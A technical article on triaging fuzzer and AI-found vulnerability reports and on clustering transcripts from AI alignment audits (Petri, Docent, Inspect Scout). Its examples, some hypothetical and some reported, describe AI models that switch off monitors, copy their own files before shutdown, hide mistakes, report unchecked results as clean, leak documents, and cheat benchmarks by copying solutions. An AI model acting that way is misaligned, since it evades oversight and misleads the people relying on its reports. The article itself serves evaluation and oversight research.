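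Thirty minutes per group is an assumption, and the available timings vary widely. The researcher who matched 100 Eclipse reports to ranked lists of known groups needed little more than a minute per report, but matching is only the second of the six steps. Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of the download tool curl, writes in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) that assessing one vulnerability report takes hours to days. He adds that confirmed bugs are usually quick to fix, so most of the work at curl is assessing the reports.

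In the kernel, the delay from report to fix is much longer. Bai and colleagues examined 6,946 fixed syzbot bugs. When the fix was in a different part of the code from the crash, the median bug took 55 days to fix, compared with 33 for the rest. These are calendar days, including waiting time, so they don't measure hours worked. They do suggest that bugs take longer to fix when the crash is far from its cause, which also makes crashes harder for tools to group correctly.

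### Backlogs in compilers and the Linux kernel

Some developers have responded to the backlog by turning the fuzzer off. Chen and colleagues describe the usual routine with a compiler fuzzer as running it overnight, then spending the morning sorting the failures and reporting those that are new and important. They knew of several industrial compiler developers who stopped using Csmith because this work was no longer worth their time, although the fuzzer was still finding bugs. This is an anecdote without numbers, but GCC at least had plenty of known bugs for a fuzzer to find again. In November 2012, its bug database held 2,403 open bugs of at least normal severity, with a median age of well over two years.

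Syzbot runs continuously, so its backlog is easier to follow. Jiang and colleagues counted 979 open kernel bugs in late April 2021, the oldest from November 2017. *Auto-invalidating old syzbot reports?* (Biggers, 2022) gives 888 for June 2022, 577 of them more than a year old. The number had passed 1,500 by the end of 2024, and *Rethinking Kernel Program Repair* (2025) still reports over 1,500 open bugs in November 2025, along with more than 6,500 fixed ones.

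The number of open bugs doesn't show how many reports were closed without a fix. *Syzbot BoF* (Nogikh, Potapenko and colleagues, 2025) states that syzbot had reported more than 13,500 bugs to the mailing lists since 2017. If about 6,500 were fixed and 1,500 were open, roughly 5,500 had been closed some other way, for example as duplicates, as invalid or automatically.

Relabelling bugs can also shorten the list of open ones. Syzbot's monthly reports on bpf, the part of the kernel that runs small programs supplied by users, listed 23 open bugs in April 2026 and 11 in July 2026, but the number of fixed bugs rose by only six. The July report also mentions six low-priority issues, a category missing from the April report, so about half of the drop may come from the new label.

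Kernel developers disagree about whether to work through the backlog. Theodore Tso, who maintains a Linux file system, wrote in *Policy regarding linux-next only changes* (2026) that the syzbot bugs he sees require administrator rights or unusual abuse, such as changing a file system while it is in use. He would like syzbot to be more selective. Tetsuo Handa (2026) replied that a minor bug in one module can prevent syzbot from discovering a critical bug in another. A kernel that keeps crashing at the same place never reaches the code beyond it. According to a later message in the thread, anyone who wants every bug fixed has to persuade companies to fund the work.

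### Vulnerabilities found by AI models

Language models can now find so many vulnerabilities that even projects that never ran a large fuzzing campaign have the same problem. The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic. In April 2026 it started Project Glasswing, in which the company and about 50 partners use a model called Claude Mythos Preview to search important software for vulnerabilities. Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself. Six outside security firms reproduce and rate some of the findings before they go to the maintainers, the people responsible for a project's code. Others go to maintainers without this check, sometimes because the maintainers asked for them.

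The table combines figures from Anthropic's May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), and its disclosure dashboard (2026) as of November. The May figures for reports and patches come from Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026), which describes an analysis by the security company Tuskira.

| Open-source findings | May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
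| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Valid, as a share of those reviewed | 90.6% (only findings the model rated high or critical) | 94.2% |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Of these, sent without the outside check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | about 6% | 12% |

Tuskira calculated that about 25 reports a day went out in spring, while maintainers fixed about 1.5 bugs a day. The totals in the table imply about 21 reports and a little over three patches a day between May and November. The daily gap has narrowed, but the number of reported bugs without a known patch still rose from about 1,500 to 4,458.

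The normal delay between a report and its patch no longer explains much of the gap for the reports sent by May, because the 90 days that projects normally have before the details become public ended in August. Even if all 629 patches known in November were for those 1,596 reports, about 60 per cent of the reports would still have no patch. The true unpatched share may be lower, because some maintainers fix bugs without announcing it and Anthropic has since discarded some reports as duplicates.

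The high share of valid findings also calls for caution, because Anthropic counts a finding as valid if the bug is real, even if someone had already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it. The firms had reviewed only 17 per cent of the candidates, giving priority to those that looked serious, so the rate may not hold for the rest.

Triage can miss duplicates until after they have been reported. Anthropic publishes a ledger with a fingerprint of each finding that it has reported or plans to report. When the security company VulnCheck (2026) examined the ledger in July, 2 of its 2,736 entries were labeled "duplicate" and another 245 were withdrawn. In November, three totals on Anthropic's dashboard, including the number of reports, were lower than a month before. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that many reported findings had turned out to be duplicates of the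 company's other findings. Maintainers had therefore received the same bug more than once from Anthropic, even though the company was trying to avoid this.

The published entries show why counting is difficult here too. One FreeBSD finding describes two flaws in different functions and received two CVE numbers. A finding in the remote-desktop program FreeRDP also has two. Its title places the overflow in `sanitizer_common_interceptors.inc`, a file from the sanitizer, not FreeRDP, so a stack hash should leave that frame out.

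Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, finds it suspicious that almost none of the vulnerabilities had patches, and criticises Anthropic for asking the public to trust figures without details. The ledger partly addresses this, since outsiders can later check a published finding against its fingerprint, but they can't check the tens of thousands of candidates that never reach the ledger.

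Companies that search their own code report faster repairs. According to Anthropic, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. Customers of Anthropic's scanning product, which used a less capable model, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference mainly to companies repairing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and a slower process of private disclosure. A company can also limit how many reports it gets by choosing how much to scan, which volunteers can't do.

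### Invalid reports and valid ones that nobody has time for

Maintainers' first complaints were about invalid reports. Stenberg describes one in which the supposedly faulty function didn't exist and the sender had made up the debugger session, the crash and the register contents. Curl stopped paying for vulnerability reports at the start of February 2026. It also left HackerOne, the platform that handled them, but returned a month later, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026).

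By October, Stenberg was saying that few reports were invented any more, but that reports kept arriving in large numbers. Many described a bug correctly but misjudged its importance for security, and several people often reported the same bug because they had used the same tools. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, dates this change to spring 2026, when stronger models became available to selected users.

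In May, Linus Torvalds described the kernel's private security list as "almost entirely unmanageable", mainly because of duplicate reports. Each of these may be correct, in which case a filter for invalid reports would let them all through. A tool for grouping crashes could catch them only if the senders included a crash to compare.

Invalid reports still arrive, though. On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting submissions to its reward programme for open-source software after a sharp rise in invalid and irrelevant ones. TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem* reports that the company will reconsider the decision in early 2027.

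The small team behind the encryption library OpenSSL says its security address received about nine reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and now receives as many as 70. Of a little over 400 vulnerability reports in twelve months, 43 led to a CVE. The project writes in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People* that the others took about as much expert attention, and sometimes more, because it is often harder to rule out an exploit than to confirm one.

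With these figures, judging reports takes more time than fixing vulnerabilities, the reverse of the fuzzing example. Suppose it takes four hours to judge a report and another four to fix a vulnerability. Seventy reports would need 280 hours of judging but only about 28 of fixing, which together make almost two full-time jobs. Nine reports would need about 40 hours in all. The kernel developers mainly lack people to write and review fixes, while OpenSSL would gain most from faster judging.

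### What the remedies change

**Demanding a reproducer** shifts some of the work to the sender and gives the maintainer something a machine can check. GitHub now requires a working demonstration of the attack and its concrete impact. It also closes reports in excluded categories, which can damage the sender's reputation on HackerOne. Requiring a reproducer should stop reports of invented crashes, but it also puts some real bugs at a disadvantage. In Bai and colleagues' study of fixed kernel bugs, 45 per cent of the bugs that depend on the timing of parallel operations had no reproducer, compared with 22 per cent of the others.

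Invented reports to curl became rare after its bounty ended. This is the closest there is to a before-and-after test of removing the financial incentive, but models improved in the same months, so it isn't possible to tell how much ending the bounty contributed.

**Demanding a patch** gives the sender more work. Torvalds wants people who find bugs with AI to send patches. The team that developed VEGA, a model-based tool that audits kernel code, tried to produce them on a larger scale. Tan (2026) reports in *VEGA* that the tool had found hundreds of valid bugs since February. From March, student volunteers worked on fixes for more than 100 of them, but some patches weren't good enough, and the remaining queue was still too large for the team. Maintainers also need time to review patches, and even accepted patches can be wrong. At least 4 per cent of the fixes in Bai and colleagues' data repair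 another fix in the same data.

**Limiting the number of reports** protects maintainers but leaves the finders with a backlog of unreported bugs. Tan proposes checking VEGA's reports for duplicates, sending them by hand at a limited rate, and publishing the less serious findings on a dashboard. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down. VulnCheck estimated in spring that, at the pace so far, Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to get through its candidates, or 2.2 years excluding those already sent. In the meantime, other people, possibly including attackers, would probably find many of the same bugs.

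A limit works better if the sender chooses well what to send. Wolf and Cochran (2026) report in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* that in a joint pilot, the two companies GitHub and Microsoft started with thousands of unfiltered findings from AI tools and, after checking them, privately sent a total of 99 reports to six open-source projects. A complete stop like Google's also blocks the good reports. Slow handling can have a similar effect. The security researcher Shubham Shah told Help Net Security that he can't see himself continuing to send original research to programmes that treat him like a sender with no track record.

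**Paying people to sort reports** adds working hours where judging reports is the bottleneck. Anthropic's six firms have confirmed about 6,000 findings, faster than any group of volunteers would have. But only 1,862 had reached maintainers through the firms by November. Some of the rest are duplicates or known bugs, and Anthropic also cites limited capacity for reporting. Extra reviewers mostly move the queue to the next step unless someone also pays for the fixes. At least five industry groups promising such help formed within about two months in 2026, but their announcements don't yet show how many bugs they will fix.

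**Automatic closing** shortens the list of bugs without human effort. It makes sense for bugs that other changes have already fixed, which Biggers considered common among syzbot's old reports. A member of the syzbot team explains in a reply to Biggers that syzbot automatically closes an old bug only if it has no reproducer. If there is a reproducer, syzbot can search the kernel's history for the change that stopped the crash. This rule is sensible, but it affects timing bugs most because they lack reproducers most often. Bugs closed this way should have a separate label so that nobody counts them as fixed.

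**Automated repair** is the only one of these remedies that directly reduces the hours per fix. The syzbot team planned to test AI-written patches in 2026, if they were precise enough, and to have a person review them before they reached the mailing list. Evidence on how well automated repair works for the kernel is still limited. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026) points out that researchers had not systematically tested modern repair agents on kernel crashes, and that earlier studies used old bugs whose fixes the models may have seen in training. Bai and colleagues add that repair tools tend to assume a reliable reproducer and a known location for the cause, which many real reports lack.

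How much such patches help depends on how often they are right. Suppose reviewing one takes an hour, and a bad one leaves the engineer with the full four-hour fix:

```
average hours per fix = 1 + share of bad patches × 4
```

If half of the patches are good, a fix takes three hours on average, just fast enough for the 80-hour team from the first example to keep up. If only a quarter are good, a fix takes four hours, and the team has gained nothing. This calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises every bad patch. If the reviewer accepted a patch that stops the crash but leaves the flaw in place, the group would be closed and the bug would come off the list.

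## Grouping the transcripts of auditing agents

A stack hash works because a program's functions keep their names from one run to the next. Almost nothing stays the same between audits. One model writes the scene, the user's messages and the results of simulated tools, and another writes the answers, so two audits from the same seed instruction rarely share a whole sentence. Removing exact duplicates, which greatly shrinks most collections of crashes, would therefore remove hardly any transcripts.

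Exact matching works on text from a real program, such as an error message. *Taxi* (2026) describes a tool that clusters the steps of many agent runs. One cluster consisted of near-identical login failures in unrelated runs, all caused by a single revoked credential. Matching works much less well on text that models write. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, looked for refusals in cybersecurity tests by searching for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". They found a few, but models refuse in many ways, and some clear refusals contained no obvious keyword.

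### Four possible keys

Without a stack trace, a tool needs another key, meaning the part of each record that it compares. An audit offers four: the seed instruction, the judge's dimensions, the sequence of tool calls, and a summary in which a model describes what the target did. Each can overcount or undercount, as these invented cases show:

| Key | Overcounting: one behaviour, several groups | Undercounting: several behaviours, one group |
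|---|---|---|
| Seed instruction | The target reports its employer to outsiders in a hospital scene and in a bank scene. | In the same scene, the target switches off a monitor in one audit and lies about a file in another. |
| Judge dimension | The target switches off a monitor and denies it, which raises its scores for deception, self-preservation and general misalignment. | "User deception" covers both invented test results and a concealed mistake. |
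| Tool calls | The target reads two files before emailing a regulator in one audit, and three in another. | The target reads a file and sends an email in both audits, but only one email is honest. |
| Summary | One summary has "contacted the regulator", another "leaked internal documents". | "Reported a clean result without evidence" fits both a check that the target skipped and a tool that returned nothing. |

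The seed instruction is exact and easy to compare. But it records where an audit started, not what went wrong, much like the sample input that a fuzzer changed. *ProbeLLM* (2026) warns of the same problem with single questions to a model, where grouping failures by the text of the question sorts them by topic and mixes different kinds of error.

Judge dimensions are usually much broader than causes. In *ProbeAgent*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) sorted 961 failures of AI agents into eight fixed categories and also grouped them by cause. Their tool spread the 264 failures in the "incomplete" category over 163 groups. In some of these failures, the agent planned an action but never carried it out, while in others it did the work but didn't save the file. A judge can also give a high score on the wrong dimension. Anthropic found that Petri's judge sometimes marked a transcript as "misaligned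 behavior" against its own rubric, seemingly because something else in the transcript was worth flagging. Adding dimensions such as "needs attention" sometimes helped.

Tool calls look like the part of a transcript closest to stack frames. However, Petri's auditor invents the tools, so their names can change from one audit to the next, and a conversation about flattery may contain no tool calls. *Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026) mapped the actions of an agent system that decides on access requests, and the map had only three steps. To separate good runs from bad ones, the method had to cluster the text of the answers, where 58 runs stated a rule for allowing access and 37 apologised and refused.

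Most recent methods group transcripts by their summaries, because a summary can describe any behaviour and omit incidental details. The grouping mistakes are harder to predict, because they depend on what the summarising model happened to include.

### Several behaviours in one transcript

ASan gives one report per run, but a target model continues after it misbehaves. One transcript may therefore contain a lie in one branch and reckless advice in another, and a tool that puts each transcript in only one group will lose one of the two behaviors.

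Grouping incidents is better than grouping whole transcripts. Each incident needs its own record with the transcript, the branch, the messages involved and a description. Huang and colleagues record agent failures this way, so one failed run can produce several records. A report should give both the number of incidents and the number of transcripts, since the two will differ.

The boundaries between behaviours are also unclear. A target may praise a plan, then play down its risks, then help a confused user carry it out, and people will disagree about where flattery turns into encouraging a delusion. Two bugs in a program can be just as hard to tell apart, but a developer can point to the lines that need changing. Dubois and colleagues handled unclear boundaries by using four classes of refusal: none, partial, indirect and critical. They also chose not to stop at the first sign of refusal,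 because some models hesitate and then do the task. For audits, it helps to include a borderline example in each group's definition and to let an incident belong to two groups if it fits both.

### Cutting a transcript to the decisive turns

Like a crashing input, a transcript is easier to compare when it is shorter. The simplest way to shorten one is to keep only the messages that the judge cites and a few turns on either side. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of agents on investment banking tasks, uses a model to find the earliest step where the agent did something clearly wrong. *Transect* (2026) divides long runs into phases with predefined labels and links each phase to the original turns.

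Shrinking is so useful for crashes because a rerun confirms that the shorter input still fails. None of these cuts has that guarantee. Someone who deletes a turn from an audit can rerun the target, but the target's answers vary, so one rerun proves little. Later messages may also refer to the deleted turn.

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) tests how well people and models find the decisive mistake in a failed run. The agent attempted 150 tasks eight times each. It succeeded every time on 77 tasks and failed every time on 28. Only 21 tasks had a mix of successes and failures that made a failed run informative. Even then, the replay could reconstruct only 70 of 94 selected runs.

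Two annotators gave exactly the same answer for 15 of 30 failed runs. A decisive mistake should also lower the agent's chance of success when it continues from that point. That chance didn't fall for 9 of the 12 tested steps that a model had named, or for 5 of the 10 that a person had named. A cut transcript is therefore useful for comparison, but the team needs to keep the full one.

### From scores to named groups

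The usual way of grouping transcripts has seven steps, most of which have a counterpart in crash triage:

| Step | Transcripts | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Score | A judge rates each transcript on every dimension. | A sanitizer reports an invalid access. |
| 2. Filter | The team keeps transcripts above a chosen score. | Hardly necessary, since every saved input made the program fail. |
| 3. Summarise | A model answers one fixed question about each transcript. | A tool removes library frames and memory addresses from the stack trace. |
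| 4. Compare | A tool embeds the summaries, or a model compares them. | A tool hashes or embeds the traces. |
| 5. Cluster | A tool groups similar summaries. | A tool groups equal or similar traces. |
| 6. Name | A model writes a name or description for each group. | The top function names serve as a name. |
| 7. Open examples | A person reads the cited messages in several transcripts. | A person reruns an input in a debugger. |

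The filter in step 2 determines which behaviours can form a group. A score of 7 has no fixed meaning, since Anthropic considers Petri's scores informative mainly in comparison with each other. A team therefore has to choose the threshold by reading transcripts on either side of it, and repeat this after changing the judge model.

In step 3, every transcript should get the same question, which shouldn't suggest the answer. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a study of models that solve tasks together, asks what went wrong in each failed conversation without listing possible failures. A list would push the model answering the question towards groups the researchers already had in mind. Huang and colleagues record four things about each failure: what the agent did or failed to do, at what point, under which condition, and what it should have done instead. These questions also suit audits, where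 the condition often distinguishes two similar acts.

The summary should also leave out details specific to the project. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) summarises each of an agent's actions in two lines of about ten words, one for what the agent did and one for why. The instructions forbid the names of files, functions and libraries, so that the same act in two projects gets nearly the same summary. Embedding the raw text instead of the summaries increased the number of actions a reviewer would open before finding the first clear case of cheating. The number rose from 3 to 31 on one coding benchmark, and from 1 to 3 and from 4 to 8 on two others.

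For steps 4 and 5, most tools use embeddings, as GPTrace does for crash reports. A model can also sort the failures directly. In *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (2026), a model compares each new failure with the descriptions of all existing groups. It then either adds the failure to a group, improving the group's name if necessary, or starts a new one. Old failures stay in their groups when new ones arrive, which is an advantage when people are already working on them. But the groups probably depend on the order in which failures arrive, as AFL's count of unique crashes does, because early failures affect the descriptions used to sort later ones.

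Names in step 6 tend to be vague. *The Collaboration Tax* bans general words such as "verification", "communicate" and "format" from the names of its 16 clusters. Huang and colleagues apply a stricter test: a model checks whether a description fits every failure in the group and none of the 15 most similar failures outside it. If the description fails the test, the group gets no accepted description. This is slower than naming a group from a few typical members, but it can reveal that the group contains two different kinds of failure.

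### What a summary leaves out

A case in *Taxi* shows how a summary can hide a cause. Several agents searched for text, got the result "no matches found" and went on as if the text didn't exist. The search tool was at fault because it treated certain search patterns as a failure to match. A summary such as "wrongly concluded that the function was missing" is correct both for these runs and for a run in which the agent searched the wrong folder. The team can fix the tool in an afternoon, but correcting the agent's carelessness may require training.

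Audits carry the same risk, since the auditor simulates the tools. Suppose a user asks for a safety check. In one audit, the target never calls the checking tool and reports that everything is fine. In another, it calls the tool, the auditor returns an empty result, and the target gives the same report. "Reported a clean result without evidence" describes both transcripts, and their vectors may be identical. If they are, no clustering method can separate them. Asking what the tool returned as well would have kept them apart.

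A summarising model can also miss the significance of an action. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench, some agents read the project's version history and copied the official solution from it. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 one of these actions, the model called the command "a routine investigation step". It recognised the problem only after they gave it a report on the loophole. A summary by the same model might have placed the action among thousands of harmless ones.

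Stack traces lose information too. For example, a faulty function that returns before the crash is missing from the trace. But a deduplication tool drops frames by a fixed rule that an engineer can read, while what a summary omits varies from one transcript to the next.

To limit the damage, the summariser should quote the decisive messages before describing them, as Petri's judge does. Anthropic reports that this greatly reduced invented details. Each summary should also include the numbers of those messages, and every later step should keep them. Transluce's *Docent Agent*, part of the manual for a transcript analysis tool, warns that each step can cite only the items it receives directly. If the clustering step receives only summaries, its report can't link back to the transcripts.

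### How well clustering separates causes

The most detailed test so far is by Huang and colleagues. They collected 1,244 failures from 22 combinations of models and agent software, and their tool sorted these into 565 groups. Its main safeguard is a rule against chains of similar neighbours, which HDBSCAN can also form:

```
average similarity within the group − highest similarity to any outsider ≥ margin
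```

Suppose the members of a group have an average similarity of 0.70, and the closest outsider has a similarity of 0.66 to one of them. The difference is 0.04, so the tool keeps the group if the required margin is 0.02. If the required margin is 0.05, the tool removes the weakest links until the group splits, then checks the pieces.

The tool sorted 961 of the failures into 505 groups with this rule and 23 without it. One of the 23 contained 650 failures. To check the groups, the researchers held back some failures, assigned them to groups by description and had a model judge whether each one matched. It judged that 91.8 per cent matched with the rule and 78.0 per cent without it. The model also helped to form the groups, by comparing pairs of failures that were neither clearly similar nor clearly different. These 7,449 comparisons apparently didn't improve the groups, since a version that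 used a single similarity threshold instead scored 92.1 per cent.

Two annotators also checked the descriptions against 30 failures. They accepted the assigned description for 90 per cent of the failures, on average, and rejected a similar description from another group 83 per cent of the time. In the remaining 17 per cent, a failure seemed to fit two groups, so the tool may have split one cause between groups or written a description too loosely.

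These results are better evidence about undercounting than about overcounting, because the agreement score has no counterpart to inverse purity, and a tool that split every cause into two groups could still score well. With 565 groups for 1,244 failures, someone who reads one example per group saves only about half the work. Grouping should save more in a normal round of audits, because these failures were unusually varied as a result of the tool's search for new kinds of failure.

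Comparing sets of runs can help where clustering works poorly. Zhong and colleagues look for actions that are common in one set and rare in another, such as runs of a new model and runs of an older one on the same tasks. On three coding benchmarks, a reviewer would find the first confirmed case within about four actions, 6 to 23 times sooner than in random order. An approach based on HDBSCAN took up to 87 actions, even though the researchers had tuned it with the correct answers. The comparison doesn't help with behaviour equally common in both sets, and it may miss behaviour that occurs in only one or two runs.

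None of these tests used transcripts from alignment audits. In most of the tests, a program could check whether the agent had failed, whereas an audit usually depends on a judge's opinion. The methods should work less well on audits, but nobody has measured by how much.

### Checking a cause without a patch

The one-fix test for bugs doesn't work for a model's behaviour, because retraining changes many behaviours at once. The test still works when the cause lies outside the model. Transluce, a research lab, found that agents in a cybersecurity benchmark were calling software that wasn't installed. Installing it raised GPT-4o's success rate from 68.6 to 78 per cent. Zhong and colleagues found that the version history of the coding benchmark Commit0 still contained the original solutions. After the maintainers removed them, the score of one model, MiniMax-M2.5, fell from 50.0 to 18.8 per cent.

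To test a suspected cause inside the model, a team can change the setting and keep the suspected trigger. Huang and colleagues built new tasks this way and reran the same agent. Of the 119 explanations they tested, 48 recurred in none of the new tasks, 26 recurred in some but fewer than two thirds, and 20 recurred in at least two thirds. The other 25 had too few new tasks for a verdict. An explanation that never recurs may be wrong, or it may describe a difficulty specific to the original task.

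Anthropic did something similar with Petri after finding that models sometimes report their employers to outsiders. The researchers varied one factor at a time and found that three had a consistent effect: how much freedom the target had, whether the organisation's leaders were involved and how serious the wrongdoing was. Some targets reported harmless acts, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. These results support treating transcripts from different scenes as one finding. For in-depth study of a single behaviour, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* recommends Petri Bloom, which generates a set of tests for that behaviour.

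### The tools in 2026

Four tools or worked examples cover different parts of the pipeline:

| Tool | What it produces | What is left for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Petri | Scores, written reasons and links to messages for each transcript | Choosing a threshold and grouping |
| Inspect Scout | A category, count or yes-or-no answer for each transcript, with an explanation | Deciding what to look for |
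| Docent | A report, with groups if the user asks for them | Defining the failure and checking the groups |
| OpenAI's example | Ranked behaviour patterns and a list of suspicious steps | Adapting it to real data |

**Petri**, now maintained by Meridian Labs, comes with more than 170 seed instructions and 38 scoring dimensions. Its scores are meant for sorting and filtering transcripts, and they can't replace groups because there are so many of them. In the pilot, five judges scored each of 7,770 transcripts, which makes about 1.4 million scores if each judge filled in all 36 dimensions that existed then. Petri's viewer shows each audit from the auditor's side, which helps a reader recognise a failure that the auditor caused.

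**Inspect Scout**, which the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) built with Meridian Labs, runs scanners over thousands of transcripts in parallel. A scanner is either a text search or a model asked a fixed question. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* lists ready-made scanners for refusals, awareness of being tested, and calls to missing tools.

Dubois and colleagues, mostly at UK AISI, describe a procedure with seven steps: define the purpose, organise the transcripts, read some of them, narrow the question to visible signals, build a scanner, check it against human labels and use the results. They designed it to find behaviour that someone has already noticed. To catch behaviour that no one has noticed yet, they propose adding an "other" category with an explanation. Growth in that category would suggest that the list of categories is incomplete.

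**Docent**, by Transluce, answers questions about a collection of transcripts. It used to cluster search results directly, but Transluce no longer recommends this as the main method. In Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, a model first answers a question about each transcript, such as whether the agent tried to open files that don't exist. A separate step then groups the answers, for instance by root cause. Readers can see the plan, so they can trace how the report was produced.

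**OpenAI's example**, published with the company Slalom, uses 992 simulated orders for electric cars. The software turns each run with a warning sign into a short document, embeds the documents and clusters them with HDBSCAN. It names each cluster after words that are common inside it and rare elsewhere, then ranks the clusters by how frequent and severe they are. For the top cluster, it lists steps that often come shortly before the warning sign. OpenAI stresses that this list doesn't prove a cause.

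Two choices in the example need care. Each document includes the type of order, so runs may cluster partly because they had the same task. This may also explain some of the connection between patterns and types of order in a later chart. The default settings also require at least 24 runs per cluster in a collection of this size, compared with two crashes for GPTrace.

### 1,700 transcripts, grouped twice

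In a hypothetical round of audits, five auditor models each run 170 seed instructions twice against one target. This produces 1,700 transcripts, of which the judge flags 102. For simplicity, each flagged transcript shows one behaviour.

Grouped by seed instruction, the 102 transcripts form 40 groups. A reader would conclude that the target misbehaves in 40 of 170 scenes, or 24 per cent, and might expect about 40 separate problems. After a dozen groups, the reader would probably notice the same few behaviours returning. Grouped by described behaviour, the same transcripts form nine groups:

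| Described behaviour | Transcripts | Seed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a clean result without evidence | 31 | 14 |
| Praises a user's dangerous plan | 22 | 9 |
| Sends internal documents to outsiders | 15 | 6 |
| Gives harmful instructions as part of a story | 12 | 4 |
| Acts strangely in a scene that makes no sense | 9 | 7 |
| Switches off a monitor | 6 | 3 |
| Copies its own files before a shutdown | 4 | 2 |
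| Hides its own mistake | 2 | 2 |
| Changes another agent's instructions | 1 | 1 |

This reader sees nine findings. The largest appears in 14 scenes, so it is unlikely to depend on any one of them. The numbers in the last column add up to 48 because eight of the 40 seed instructions led to two behaviours each. Someone who opened only one transcript per seed instruction could have missed one of the two behaviours for each of those eight.

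The nine scenes that make no sense are failed audits. To find their source, the reader can use lift, a ratio from OpenAI's example that divides a pattern's share in one part of the data by its share overall. Suppose one auditor model ran 20 of the 102 flagged audits, including eight of these nine. The pattern's share is 8/20 for that auditor and 9/102 overall, so the lift is about 4.5. With a lift that high, the team should look at the auditor before blaming the target.

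The largest group contains a second fault. In 23 of its 31 transcripts, the target never ran the check, but in the other eight, the simulated tool returned nothing. A reader who opens one transcript at random has a 26 per cent chance of seeing the tool fault, and opening five raises the chance only to 80 per cent. But all eight come from two seed instructions that produced no other transcripts in this group. Opening one transcript for each of the group's 14 seed instructions would guarantee finding the fault.

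The seed instruction is therefore a poor main key but a good secondary one, much like the line numbers in a minor hash. Dividing all nine groups by seed instruction gives 48 subgroups. Reading one transcript from each subgroup takes more work than reading one from each group, but still covers less than half of the 102 transcripts. In this example, it would show eight tendencies of the target and two faults in the audits. Excluding the 17 transcripts that those faults produced lowers the share of audits with real misbehaviour from 6 to 5 per cent.

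Group sizes are a poor guide to what the team should fix first. The target changed another agent's instructions only once, but only one seed instruction, which ran ten times, led to that behaviour. With ten more seed instructions like it, the group might have been one of the larger ones. The settings from OpenAI's example would make this worse, because they would still require 24 transcripts per cluster even for a set of 102. Only the largest of the nine behaviours could then form its own cluster.

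## Choosing which transcripts people read and checking the result

In the invented round of audits, the judge flagged 102 of 1,700 transcripts. The flags had ten causes: eight tendencies of the target and two faults in the audits. Suppose that in 48 of the 1,598 unflagged transcripts, the target also quietly steers users towards its maker's products, which the judge missed because it has no dimension for that. The team has time to read 60 transcripts and wants to find all eleven causes.

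### Four ways to spend 60 readings

Suppose the team reads the 60 transcripts with the highest judge scores, and the judge scores dramatic acts higher than quiet ones. Those 60 could be transcripts in which the target praises a dangerous plan (22), leaks documents (15), writes a harmful story (12), switches off a monitor (6), copies files (4) or changes instructions (1). The team would read 22 examples of the same dangerous praise and none from the largest group, in which the target reports clean results without evidence.

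Reading one transcript from each of the nine groups reveals nine of the ten causes, because the largest group contains two. Dividing the groups by seed instruction gives 48 subgroups, and reading one transcript from each reveals all ten.

Furthest-point-first ordering picks the transcript least like those already on the list. But a target that skips a check and a tool that returns an empty result can produce identical summaries. If all 31 summaries in the largest group are the same, one of those transcripts comes early and the other 30 come last. A reader who stops before the last 30 sees either the target's tendency to skip the check or the tool's fault, but not both.

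A random sample of 60 unflagged transcripts has an 85 per cent chance of including at least one with the product promotion, but it shows none of the other causes.

| Rule | Causes found, out of 11 | What the reader misses |
|---|---|---|
| Highest judge score | 6 | Clean results without evidence, hidden mistakes, both audit faults, product promotion |
| One per group and seed instruction (48 readings) | 10 | Product promotion |
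| Most different first | 9 | One of the two causes in the largest group, product promotion |
| Random unflagged transcripts | 0 or 1 | Everything the judge flagged |
| 22 from the groups, 38 random unflagged | 10 or 11 | Possibly the product promotion |

In the last row, people read 14 transcripts from the largest group, one for each of its seed instructions, and one from each of the other eight groups. Those 22 readings are enough to find the ten flagged causes, and the 38 random readings have a 69 per cent chance of finding the eleventh. A real team wouldn't know which group contains a second cause, but the largest one is a reasonable guess.

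### What a clean random sample proves

The first three rules never open an unflagged transcript, so they can't show how much the judge overlooked. A random sample can, although it takes more readings than people tend to expect. If a reader finds nothing, the number of readings needed to rule out a given rate with 95 per cent confidence is:

```
readings = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − rate × share of cases the reader recognises)
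```

A reader who recognises every case needs to read 59 transcripts to rule out a rate of 5 per cent. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, assume that people recognise 80 per cent of cases and a model 50 per cent, which gives about 75 transcripts for a person and 120 for a model.

If the team spent its whole budget of 60 readings on unflagged transcripts and found no misbehaviour, up to 5 per cent of all unflagged transcripts, or nearly 80, could still show it. The judge correctly flagged 85, so it could be missing almost half of all cases. If the team read 38 unflagged transcripts and found no misbehaviour, the limit would rise to 7.6 per cent.

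### How often judges and people agree

The most useful measurements come from Mohl and colleagues, who wrote instructions for models to scan transcripts for four kinds of flaw in tests of AI agents and compared the results with human grades. Grades ran from 0 (no evidence) to 3 (a flaw that changes who passes), and 2 or more counted as a flag.

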